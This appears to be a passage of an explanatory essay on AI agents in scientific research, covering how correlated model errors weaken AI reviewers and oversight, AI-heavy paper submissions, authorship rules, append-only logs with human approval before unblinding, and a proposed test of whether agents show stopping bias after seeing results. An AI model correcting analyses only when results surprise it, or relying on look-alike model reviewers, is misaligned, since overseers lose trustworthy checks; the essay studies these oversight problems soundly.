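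People can test AI much more thoroughly than they can test a colleague. Physicists can run a network on a million simulated jets, or vary one property of a jet and see how the network's score changes. They can also have an agent repeat an analysis twenty times. Asking an agent to explain itself is less useful. In the system behind *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, every agent that carries out a task starts with no memory of earlier work. If someone later asks why the analysis excluded certain events, the agent has to answer from the files, as a person new to the analysis would.

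### Copies that make the same mistakes

Collaborations rely on second opinions, which are less useful if the people giving them tend to make the same mistakes. Several recent studies have measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation, which means estimating a quantity by rough reasoning, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. On three of four sets of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. For answers from different models it was about 0.6. The fourth set gave 0.73 and 0.37. If n answers each have uncertainty s and every pair has correlation r, the formula for two teams becomes:

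variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Averaging ten answers therefore reduces the typical error by 68% if the errors are unrelated, by 20% if their correlation r is 0.6, and by only 5% if r is 0.9. Asking one model repeatedly is nearly useless as a check on this kind of error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, describe the same problem in language models that repeat one wrong answer across many samples, so their consistency looks like a sign of accuracy.

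Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models that shared an architecture or a provider had more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

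*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07. So a weaker model may give a more independent second opinion than a rival company's best one, but it also makes more mistakes, and mixed panels were not always the most accurate.

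Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

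People share mistakes too, especially if they had the same training, so these numbers don't show that AI reviewers are worse than human ones. The numbers also come from short questions, while an agent reviewing a physics analysis has much more material. But they are a good reason not to count several agents running on one model as several reviewers. Fixed rules depend less on the model's judgment. In the particle physics system, one reviewer runs programmed checks, such as whether any efficiency is above 100%, and the agent that summarizes the reviews isn't allowed to downgrade the most serious warnings. Such rules can only catch faults that somebody anticipated.

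### More results than people can review

SODA 2027 received about 50% more submissions than expected, so the extra papers made up about a third of the total. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 (29%) were poor and relied heavily on AI. If that share is typical, AI could account for most of the increase, but one reviewer's papers aren't a random sample.

Half of those 12 papers were obviously bad, but the others took more work to recognize. Experts gave one of these good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. The conference asks reviewers to read only the first ten pages closely. This worked reasonably well when a polished opening was a sign of effort, but a language model can produce one in minutes.

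A physics collaboration can control how many analyses it takes on, but its reviewers have limited time. CMS publishes about 100 papers a year, and a signatory's turn on a review committee comes up about every eight or nine years. With ten times as many papers, it would come up more than once a year. Moreno and colleagues, who built the particle physics agents, welcome the prospect of research being limited more by ideas and reviewing than by programming. They also warn that nobody can skip thorough checking, and that an analysis with a subtle error may be more dangerous than no analysis because it inspires undeserved confidence.

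Future reviewers also have to learn the work somewhere. Moreno and colleagues think that writing analysis code teaches students little after an initial phase, and that students should spend more time on physical intuition and judging results. They insist that physicists must still be able to read the code. It is an open question whether people learn to find mistakes in analyses if they have never made any. The physicists who measured sapphire learned to do it properly through months of failure, which suggests some caution, though hanging a crystal is very different from writing code. A collaboration could require each student to do at least one analysis without agents.

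### Rules on authorship and responsibility

Publishers agree that an AI can't be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, says this is because AI tools can't take responsibility for the work. They also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Authors are fully responsible for their papers, including any part an AI tool produced.

ICMJE (2026), the medical editors' committee, added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under the recommendations, authors should tell the journal how they used AI, both in the cover letter and in the paper. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors shouldn't cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

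These policies developed in response to chatbots that help with writing. In the review *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents that do research independently also can't be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and objects to calling them scientists. The people who use these agents have to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

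CERN's general principles for AI apply to anyone who uses its computing facilities, including members of ATLAS and CMS. Under these principles, AI must not displace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability," and a person must critically assess and validate its output. LIGO isn't part of CERN, but when it publishes in the journals of the American Astronomical Society, the society's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* make authors responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

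Author lists in large collaborations mainly reward service, and an AI agent that calibrated a detector would have done more for the result than many people who sign the paper. The reason for leaving AI off these lists therefore has to be responsibility, not the size of the contribution. Large collaborations do list some authors who can't answer for a paper. CMS, for example, keeps members on its author list for a year after they die. But those members could have explained their work when they did it, and the collaboration could have held them to account.

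The rules establish who is to blame, but they can't ensure that this person can answer questions about the work. An author who can't explain a colleague's work can ask the colleague, but if an AI did the work and nobody studied it, the author has a duty to get questions resolved and no one to ask. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure can reveal that AI was involved, but not who understands a judgment and stands behind it.

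### Recording who decided what

A more detailed record would help. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that "AI was used for manuscript preparation" could mean that AI corrected the grammar or that it came up with the paper's main idea. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure, and blames SODA's vague policy for the uninformative statements the conference received.

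*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that authors state what kind of work the AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses or analyzing data, and who is responsible for verifying each contribution. They would also give the model's version, the date they used it, its instructions and its settings. The person's name is the most useful item, because it gives a critic someone to question. The code the agent wrote is a better guide to what it did than its instructions and settings, because the same instructions can lead to very different analyses.

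Moreno and colleagues' agents keep a log that they can add to but not rewrite. It records when each stage finished, what the reviewers decided, and which approaches failed and why. Before the full unblinding, the system stops and gives a person a summary, a checklist and the partial results. That person can approve the analysis, ask for changes or halt it, and the log records the decision. Ordinary collaborations rarely keep such a complete record of their failed approaches. But the log can't show how long that person spent on the analysis before approving it.

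### Three hostile questions

**A formal proof.** Anyone with a suitable computer can check that the 17 million lines contain no gap by running an independent checker, without reading the proof. Only people can check that the theorem in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis, by reading the statement and its definitions. If someone writes a theorem about numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, Lean will accept any conclusion about them, because there are no such numbers. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and specialists have checked it. So formal checking can replace reading the proof, provided that people understand what has been proved. The four computer scientists who studied the Aaronson–Ambainis proof can explain why that theorem is true, but mathematicians can so far explain the Riemann proof only in part.

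The ATLAS physicists who measured the efficiency of GN2, a neural network that tags jets, can defend the number and its uncertainty, but nobody can say why the network tagged a particular jet. The most damaging question a critic could ask is whether the calibration holds for unusual jets, such as those from a new kind of particle. To answer it, the physicists would have to find or simulate similar jets, and in a search for something new there may be no real ones to test.

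Suppose a critic asks why the AI agents' measurement of Higgs decays into tau leptons rose from 0.34 to 1.20 after the agents had seen the answer. Moreno and colleagues can explain, because this is one of the two analyses they examined closely. The agents had replaced a guessed uncertainty for the main background with a measured one. An independent version of the fit in CMS's statistics software gives the same results, which shows that the calculation is right but not that the agents made the change for a good reason. A specialist will have to study the code and notes of the other four analyses before anyone can defend them in this way.

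The critic can also ask whether the agents would have found the bad guess if the first answer had been 1.0, as expected. Human analysts can't answer that question about themselves, because they can't forget the result and try again. With agents, researchers could restart the analysis many times from just before the unblinding, show half the runs a first result of 0.34 and the other half a made-up result of 1.0, and count how often each group corrects the mistake. If 40 of 50 runs corrected it after the surprising result and only 10 of 50 after the expected one, the agents would have a stopping bias, and the team would know how large it was.
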